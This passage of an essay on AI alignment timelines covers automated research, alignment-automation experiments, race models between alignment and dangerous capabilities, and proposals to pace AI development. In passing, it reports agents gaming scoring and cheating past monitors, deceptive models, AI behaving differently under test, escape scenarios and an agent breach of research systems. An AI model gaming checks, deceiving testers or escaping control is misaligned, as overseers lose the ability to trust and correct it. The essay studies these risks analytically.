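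### Later targets, and one that arrived on time

OpenAI has since set dates for automating research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

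| Target | Announced | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team disbanded in May 2024 |
| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Reached on time |
| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |

The announcement came on 6 September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and that date gives a schedule ratio of about 1.0. The report defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which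 describes the agents' performance as still uneven.

The on-time result is useful evidence about one-year forecasts of AI capabilities, which were also fairly accurate in 2025. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because the intern is a research tool that people may not be able to trust with the research. Such tools can already help with some alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI systems reduced known faults in a model more than methods from 28 experienced researchers did. A benchmark can measure these faults, so they belong to the part of the problem that Hubinger thinks researchers have already encountered. He supports automating as much of the research as possible but thinks people must still work on the hard parts.

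In the September report, OpenAI wrote that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned AI that improves itself, and that it couldn't assume alignment would keep pace with capabilities. In 2023 the company had expected to be within a year of solving the problem by then. *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the same day as the report, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also hoped AI companies would voluntarily slow down.

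## Does AI research labour make past schedules irrelevant?

People did the work in every project examined so far. They needed training and sleep, and a project could grow only as fast as managers could hire. In 2026 AI systems began doing much of the work on some research problems, and they helped solve several that had been open for generations. If they can also do much of the work on alignment, a schedule based on human research teams could be far too long. The time saved depends on how much of the work AI can take over and how long the rest takes.

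### Two famous problems in three months

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set AI agents to work on this and other famous problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents proved that the speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

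If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked as many hours as 440 people do in a year. The work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A related problem, about fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time.

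The 88 hours don't include training the model, the decades of mathematics it had learned from, or some of the human judgment involved. OpenAI's researchers moved agents onto Navier–Stokes after seeing the result on the related problem, and passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. The researchers had started because of a rumour that other mathematicians had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see those mathematicians' work, but it can't rule out that data derived from their use of its products helped improve its models.

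On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He had worked on it with Anthropic's Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge guided the work over months, and Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone. If so, the project still depended on one expert's time, but months is a short time for a problem that had been open for 167 years.

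Forecasters did not expect this. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. According to Williams, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

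The record of past conjectures would have been an even worse guide. Six Millennium problems were open at the start of September. On Bergal's curve for conjectures, which has a half-life of 117 years, the chance that at least two of the six would be solved in a given three months is about 1 in 30,000. Picking out a surprising event afterwards can always make it look unlikely, but that doesn't explain odds this low, so the old waiting times no longer apply to problems of this kind.

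### Can AI choose good experiments?

Most alignment researchers have to train and test models. This takes computing time, which is wasted if they choose poor experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI coder does the programming, and it is the same for every attempt, so a model can't score well just by writing better code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coder and the same amount of computing time, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

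The main measure compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as a human's. Leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

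Other results from TasteVal are less dramatic. Regardless of how much computing was used, the quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to measure that drop precisely, and no human expert attempted the harder version. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation between runs.

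None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not have required invention. All eight tasks were designed to be easy to score, with results usually available within ten minutes. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up the search for improvements when there is a clear score, but weak evidence about research that needs a new idea.

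### Experiments on alignment itself

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested AI on alignment problems directly. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

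Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that they hadn't used to develop it, but another of their methods failed on the coding data.

The results were weaker outside the test. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the model gained half a point, which was within random variation. They suspect they hadn't applied the method well. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

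The August experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which AI outperformed 28 experienced researchers, covered ten known faults, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of their paper, describes the procedure. An agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, and uses it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scores the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tries again. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

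A method's score is how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closes, as a percentage. The best methods scored between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward). For all ten faults, these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

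That comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

A smaller test in the same paper is closer to what alignment researchers hope AI will do. Claude Sonnet 5 designed alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. That is impressive for two and a half days of work, but the audit could only detect faults that someone had thought to include.

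In both experiments, people first had to build a way to score the work. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck, in place of coming up with ideas and testing them.

### The part that AI can't speed up

Suppose that AI can't shorten a share s of a project's original time, and makes the rest k times faster. Then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

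As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/s. If s is 20%, the project can go at most 5 times faster. If s is 5%, the limit is 20 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run with extra processors.

| Speed-up of the work AI can do | Whole project if s = 20% | Whole project if s = 5% |
|---|---|---|
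| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 16.8 times |
| No limit | 5 times | 20 times |

The share of the project that AI can't speed up, s, hardly matters when AI is only twice as fast as people, but it matters more than anything else when AI is 100 times as fast. If s is 20%, raising AI's speed from 10 to 100 times that of people would speed up the whole project by only about a third.

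Past overruns are still relevant to the work that AI doesn't speed up. If that share, s, is 20% of a 15-year plan, the plan would take three years even if AI did everything else instantly. If the slow work took twice as long as planned, as RAND's earliest cost estimates might suggest, the plan would take six. Overruns may even grow as a proportion of the plan, because past averages include both routine and new work, and AI would remove more of the routine work, which is easier to estimate.

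The part of a project that AI doesn't speed up can also grow. A 100-day project might include five days of human review. If AI does the other 95 days' work in one day, the project takes six days. But if AI produces ten promising results and each needs five days of review, the project takes 51 days. People can avoid the extra reviews by checking only the best result, if they have a score they trust to identify it.

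There is no good measurement of s for alignment, and researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without, chosen at random. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

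That result is out of date, because the tools have improved a lot since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. People can therefore overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as they did in the first trial, and the speed-up becomes harder to measure as the tools become more useful.

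### What would stay slow?

If AI does the research, the main bottleneck may be checking it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable. Mathematicians could still accept the result because a computer had checked every step. An equally long argument that an AI system is safe would be much less convincing, because no program can check it in the same way.

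*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this objection. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, where they may not. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model can be trusted is a fuzzy task, and people may make consistent mistakes when they do it. Developers can't find out by releasing the model somewhere it could do serious harm, so they have to test something else, such as how honest the model is in an experiment, and judge how much they can infer from the result.

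AI could make errors in alignment research harder to find. Training an agent on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance rises to 20%. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people could approve a dangerous system because a large body of AI-produced research made it look safe, even if no AI was trying to deceive them.

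Experts can find it hard to agree even on which alignment research is worth doing, which makes it harder for an AI to learn good judgment from them. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. The final benchmark contains 92 comparisons, selected so that people would mostly agree, and Anthropic estimates that they do so 77% of the time. The best model it tested agreed with the researchers in 60% of cases.

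AI can also speed up checking. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent devising those methods themselves. AI can also break a difficult judgment into smaller ones, or argue both sides of a question so that a person only has to judge the point that decides it. Researchers can test such methods on models that they have deliberately made misaligned, where they know the right answer. A more capable model may get better at behaving well under observation without getting better at hiding its reasons from researchers who can inspect its internal workings.

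This reply is convincing for much of the checking. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking judgments down is useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they point out that some pieces will still be fuzzy and that existing methods for recombining them don't handle shared errors. Someone also has to decide whether a checking method that works on a deliberately misaligned model will work on a much more capable one. That decision is probably a small share of the total work, but by the formula above, even a small share can limit how fast the whole project goes.

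Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives four reasons why people must still work on the hard parts themselves. First, automation is gradual, so researchers will probably reach the hard problems while the work still needs a lot of human involvement. Second, developers have to align the AI researcher itself, which may require solving some of those problems beforehand. Third, people who haven't worked on the hard problems won't know what they need the AI researcher to do, and can't tell it how well it is doing. Fourth, there may be too little time to leave everything until the end, especially if companies are racing each other.

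The 2026 experiments give these reasons mixed support. Chen and colleagues found that their agents did no better when given a human researcher's idea to start from, which counts against the first reason where a benchmark already exists. The second looks stronger, because a monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of those attempts produced a winning method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The third fits both experiments, since people with experience of the problems had to design the tests.

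Hubinger's last reason would still apply if AI made alignment research many times faster, because AI speeds up capability research too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the proof by arguing that the same methods should work on anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

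Capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve, so they may gain more from AI than alignment researchers do. Chen and colleagues expect this gap to widen as the remaining alignment faults increasingly appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Suppose alignment would take 15 years without AI's help, and the systems that need it would arrive in 20. If AI made alignment research 5 times faster and capability research 10 times faster, alignment would take 3 years, but the systems would arrive in 2.

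## What changes when the deadline is set by others and failure may be permanent?

A chemical plant that is finished a year late doesn't run in the meantime, so the delay costs its owner money and usually does little other harm. But a developer can release a powerful AI system before anyone has finished aligning it. Alignment researchers therefore have to finish their work before the systems that need it arrive, on a schedule they don't control.

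### A race between two durations

Suppose alignment will take 4, 8 or 16 years, and AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive in 3, 6 or 12 years, with the three possibilities equally likely in each case. If the two durations are independent, all nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Dangerous systems in 3 years | In 6 years | In 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment takes 4 years | Too late | First | First |
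| Alignment takes 8 years | Too late | Too late | First |
| Alignment takes 16 years | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Alignment finishes first in three of the nine cases, a probability of about 33%. A forecaster who compared only the middle values, 8 years and 6 years, would expect alignment to finish second and would overlook that chance.

If governments or companies delayed the dangerous systems by two years, the systems would arrive in 5, 8 or 14 years. Alignment would then finish first in four combinations, because work that takes four years would be done before even the earliest arrival. In a fifth combination both would take eight years, so a slightly longer delay would let alignment finish first there too.

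Overruns have the opposite effect. If every alignment duration doubled, as the cost of the chemical plants RAND studied did from the earliest estimates, alignment would take 8, 16 or 32 years and finish first in only one of the nine combinations.

The time needed to solve alignment and the time until dangerous systems arrive probably aren't independent. AI tools can speed up both kinds of research, so dangerous systems may come early in the same cases where alignment goes quickly. But the two fields also compete for researchers and computing power, so fast progress in one could slow the other. Taken to extremes, these two links give quite different results.

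| How the durations are linked | Alignment first, no delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Both short, both middling or both long | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| One short when the other is long | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

If both durations are short or long together, alignment always finishes too late without a delay, because 4, 8 and 16 years are each longer than the matching 3, 6 and 12. The delay also helps most in that case.

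A delay could also slow alignment, because researchers learn a lot from studying the newest models. If the two-year delay added two years to alignment as well, alignment would still finish first in three of the nine combinations.

### The first critical try

The table is based on the assumption that people will know when alignment is finished. In most engineering, people find out whether the work is finished by using the product. Half of the plants RAND studied performed worse than planned after opening, and their owners then worked on the faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI developers won't get the chance to correct faults after the fact.

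In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) discusses the first critical try, the first use of an AI system powerful enough that a failure of alignment could not be undone. He accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, whose mistakes do limited damage. But he argues that they can't align a dangerous system by letting it fail and correcting it, because the failure would kill them. Whatever they learn at a safe level of capability therefore has to carry over to a level where they have never tested it. Some problems may appear only at that level, because developers can't observe what a system would do with the means to overpower them while it lacks those means.

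Yudkowsky thinks people face a deadline as well as having only one try. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all hold back, he argues, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer chips and algorithms stops everywhere. He thinks either constraint alone would be a grave threat, even if people had unlimited safe retries within the short time or unlimited time to prepare for the single try.

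Yudkowsky believes people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He would even accept an AI that carried out some vital task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. On this view, the total work might be quite ordinary, but alignment is hard because people must find the right answers before they can see which of their answers are wrong.

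### Probes, reactors and hackers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare alignment with three kinds of engineering that people already find hard. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describe the goal as reliably getting useful work from a superintelligence without a catastrophe.

Space probes are hard to get right because engineers can't reach them after launch. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but those tests don't fully reproduce conditions in space, and a mistake they miss may end the mission. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave thruster data in imperial units and another team's software expected metric. Either team could have corrected the mismatch in minutes if they had noticed it in time.

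Nuclear reactors can have a narrow safety margin. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others, and power stays level when each round of splitting causes another of the same size. In uranium fuel, about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, mostly after several seconds. If each round is larger than the last by less than about that percentage, the reaction can't keep growing without the late neutrons, so operators have time to respond. Above that margin, it can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply many times within a second. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the graphite tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction as they entered the core. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI systems that improve AI could likewise go from manageable to uncontrollable too fast for anyone to step in.

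Computer security is hard because attackers look for flaws. A bug triggered by only one input in a trillion hardly matters if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can study the program and supply that input on purpose. A capable AI system with goals of its own would search its developers' safeguards in the same way, looking for cases they missed.

These examples make each difficulty easy to understand, but they can't show how likely failure is. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, were still working more than 45 years later, and engineers have repaired their software by radio. Most nuclear reactors have run for decades without a serious accident, though their designers learned partly from accidents at other reactors. The book's case depends on alignment having all these difficulties at once. No past project had them all, so we can't estimate from history how often people would succeed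 at one that did.

### Practice and gradual failure

Critics reply that developers will have plenty of practice before the first critical try, and they have some evidence for this. In 2022, Yudkowsky's main example of a problem that wouldn't naturally appear at safe levels of capability was an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Researchers have since found early forms of this deception in models that they could still study and correct. He also guessed that deception might be the median problem, with about half the problems of superintelligence first appearing after it. If he is right, seeing deception early gives researchers a head start on many problems, but many others have yet to appear.

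Others doubt that there will be one decisive moment. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that they assume a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter, and say little about how it would arise. If capability rises in small steps and many AI systems check one another, early failures should be small enough to survive. For example, OpenAI recovered from its own agents' breach of its research systems in July 2026.

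In a discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, one commenter answers that smooth progress doesn't remove the difference between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". However small the steps, developers still have to rely on lessons from survivable failures when they reach the point where a failure could be fatal.

This answer is correct, but small steps still help. If a method works on five successive generations of models without adjustment, a developer has more reason to trust it on the sixth than if it had worked on only one. That reason is weaker if the sixth model can do something new, such as recognise every test, or if AI research speeds up so much that developers have only weeks to study each generation.

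Early failures also help only if people act on them. Transformer's *Book Review* finds the book's severe policies understandable if there may be no "warning shot" before superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 look like warning shots, which is evidence against that premise, but developers have kept building more capable models.

### A telescope nobody could repair

Some complex machines work the first time. In April 1981, the Space Shuttle's first orbital flight carried two astronauts, who returned safely. In 2012, a hovering rocket platform lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars by cable, although engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth.

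The James Webb Space Telescope is probably the best example. It operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, too far for astronauts to repair it. It had to launch folded and then open a mirror 6.5 metres wide and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. NASA counted 344 points at which a single failure could have ended the mission. Assuming independent failures, each point had to be about 99.97% reliable for even a 90% chance that all would work. They all worked, and NASA released the first full set of images in July 2022.

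NASA's 2009 plan for the James Webb Space Telescope called for a launch in June 2014 at a total cost of about $5 billion. The telescope launched in December 2021 and cost about $9.7 billion, about 1.9 times the planned amount. Counted from the start of 2009, it took about 2.4 times as long as planned.

Webb shows that people can get a very complicated machine right without a chance to fix it later, which is one clear point for the hopeful side. But they did it by finishing late. When the sunshield tore and fasteners came loose from its covers during tests in 2017 and 2018, NASA stopped to make repairs. It could do so because nobody else was about to launch an untested telescope that would endanger everyone. If the alignment durations in the first table grew by Webb's ratio, they would be about 10, 19 and 38 years, and alignment would finish first in one of the nine combinations.

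Webb's engineers also had advantages that alignment researchers lack. They knew what space was like, so they could test the telescope in a vacuum chamber at close to its working temperature. They also didn't have to worry that the telescope would behave differently because it was being tested, as an AI model might.

Webb's predecessor, Hubble, shows how a test can mislead even when nothing is trying to deceive anyone. The company that made Hubble's main mirror polished it very precisely to the wrong shape, because workers had wrongly assembled the instrument that checked it. The company discounted two less precise instruments that had shown an error. Hubble launched in 1990 and produced blurred images until astronauts corrected the problem in 1993, which they couldn't have done if Hubble had been as far away as Webb.

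A successful first use doesn't prove that a machine is safe. The joints in the Shuttle's booster rockets had a design weakness from the start, and it destroyed Challenger on the programme's 25th flight. An AI system could likewise get through its first critical try and still have a flaw that matters only in circumstances nobody has met yet.

### The vehicle without brakes

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens applies the first-try argument to the steam engine, one of the easier marks on Olah's graph. He starts with Thomas Savery, who patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Builders had not met this problem in seventy years of making steam pumps, because pumps stay in one place. Dickens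 asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765 if any mistake would be fatal.

Dickens sees two ways an easy alignment problem could end in disaster. In one, methods that worked on the last model fail on the next. A little tinkering would fix them, but the new model passes the tests and escapes before anyone sees the need. In the other, a developer knows how to align its system but skips the work for fear that a competitor will finish first. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

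The history of steam power is stronger evidence for the second danger than for the first. Owners began using steam engines early in the eighteenth century because they were useful, but boilers were still exploding well into the nineteenth, when much of the safety work remained to be done. People will buy a technology before it is safe, so even if alignment is only modestly difficult, that shouldn't reassure us much if developers can deploy AI before they have finished the work.

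Several people who replied to Dickens thought he had changed the meaning of the steam engine comparison. They suggested that Olah and Hubinger were using it for a world in which developers can learn from mistakes as they go. If so, Dickens is applying it to a harder world than they meant. He could fairly answer that nobody knows which world we are in, and that developers might not get the chance to learn from mistakes even if alignment takes little work in total.

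Another reader asked how Dickens got from "possible" to "likely". New problems can appear at any step, but developers will train many models on the way to superintelligence, and most steps may bring nothing fatal. Over 20 successive models, a 1% chance of irreversible failure at each gives a total risk of 18%, and a 5% chance gives 64%. The total passes one half at about 3.4% per model. Dickens therefore needs only a fairly small risk at each step, but he gives no evidence that the risk is above or below 3.4%.

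The missing brakes were also more foreseeable than the story implies. Wagon drivers had long used drag shoes, metal plates wedged under a wheel, to slow heavy loads downhill, so someone who knew both wagons and steam engines could have pointed out the problem. This is a reason to have outsiders look for faults in a new system before its first use. Such reviews help less with a superintelligence, since nobody has experience of one.

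### Moving the deadline

In the table, a two-year delay raised the chance that alignment comes first from three in nine to four in nine. Companies and governments can choose to create such a delay, and in 2026 many of the people building AI systems began asking for the means to do it.

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories warned that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not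 yet ask for a slowdown.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the next ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely.

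Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days for now. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates how little delay the 14-day wait would add. He assumes that Anthropic trains six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them, and that nothing else progresses during each wait. The same calculation applies to the longer waits, and the dangerous systems in the first table would be delayed by the combined length of the waits.

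| Wait per generation | Total over six generations | Alignment first |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 3 of 9 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 3 of 9 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 4 of 9 |

Because there are only nine combinations, a delay makes no difference until it passes a year, but with a smoother range of durations, even 84 days would help slightly. The totals are also upper limits, because developers can keep improving models with their existing tools.

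However, a wait could help alignment research more than its length suggests. Anthropic's rule bars the company from using the new model to make future models more capable, but its alignment researchers can use it immediately. If the model made their work five times faster, they would make as much progress in 90 days as they would in 450 days without it. This depends on separating alignment research from research that makes models more capable, which isn't always possible. For example, training on people's ratings began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots far more useful.

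Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt longer waits whatever its competitors do, or abandon the project. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead to use for alignment when it matters, so the company may not think it can adopt longer waits. A 14-day wait fits within a month, but a 60-day wait would let a rival overtake.

A dispute over whether one company should stop alone had already begun that autumn. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). He wanted to keep open the option of the more careful companies getting as far ahead as they can and then using their lead to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that people who simply want their own side to win have much the same plan. In the table's terms, racing ahead brings the dangerous systems closer in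 exchange for a more careful developer at the end. Whether that is a good trade depends heavily on how much of the lead remains by then.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a less absolute stop, in which one leading company halts its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no one else follows. The company would risk a limited amount of time to find out whether its rivals will cooperate. Irving admits that the evidence about whether a pause is working would be ambiguous, and that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence.

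Other critics distrust the people making the proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, while developers of the many small, custom models that businesses use could not. This is a serious objection to compulsory audits if they cover small developers. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would apply to frontier models and restrain the leading company first.

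Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. This objection is about who decides when to slow down, and a public agency with the power to extend the wait would partly answer it.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, as Transformer describes it, an international authority would monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, publishing research on more efficient AI would be illegal, and treaties backed by the threat of bombing data centres would enforce the rules. The plan follows from Yudkowsky's view that a deadline can be put off only temporarily while chips and algorithms keep improving. Governments haven't yet agreed even to a 90-day wait, and this plan would be much harder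 to agree on. In the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

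## When the outside view and the inside view disagree, which should prevail?

People who expect alignment to go well and people who expect it to fail both cite history as evidence. Optimists point out that no invention has wiped out humanity, and that engineers made boilers and aeroplanes safer as problems appeared. Pessimists point to projects that ran late and first attempts that failed. Both groups are taking an outside view, but they disagree about which past cases are similar to alignment.

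The records of past inventions and of project overruns both support weaker conclusions than the people who cite them want. A list of past inventions will show no extinctions even if some of the inventions were very dangerous, because nobody would be left to write about one that had killed everyone. Most late projects do little harm beyond the delay. Overruns suggest that alignment will take longer than planned, but that delay leads to disaster only if dangerous systems arrive before alignment is solved.

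### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn wrote about in 1866. The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more common in one than in the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts this definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek.

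In one example, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. Ten of those attending were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we treat him as a scout and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data, but here the two small classes give different answers, and the narrowest class, Canadian scouts, has no members besides Alfred to provide data.

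In this example, the counts happen to be enough to answer the question. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Combining the counts this way gives a better answer than any of the three frequencies.

Nobody has such exact facts about alignment. It counts as a software project, a research goal in AI, an open problem and the first use of a dangerous machine, and each class has a different record. The narrowest class would be finished attempts to align AI systems much more capable than people, and there have been none.

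Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose one hospital model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of returning within 12 weeks, and another gives the same patients 30%. If 290 return, the first model is clearly wrong, and the hospital can correct it. With only one patient, either outcome is compatible with both models. A forecast of when alignment will be solved is like a forecast for one patient.

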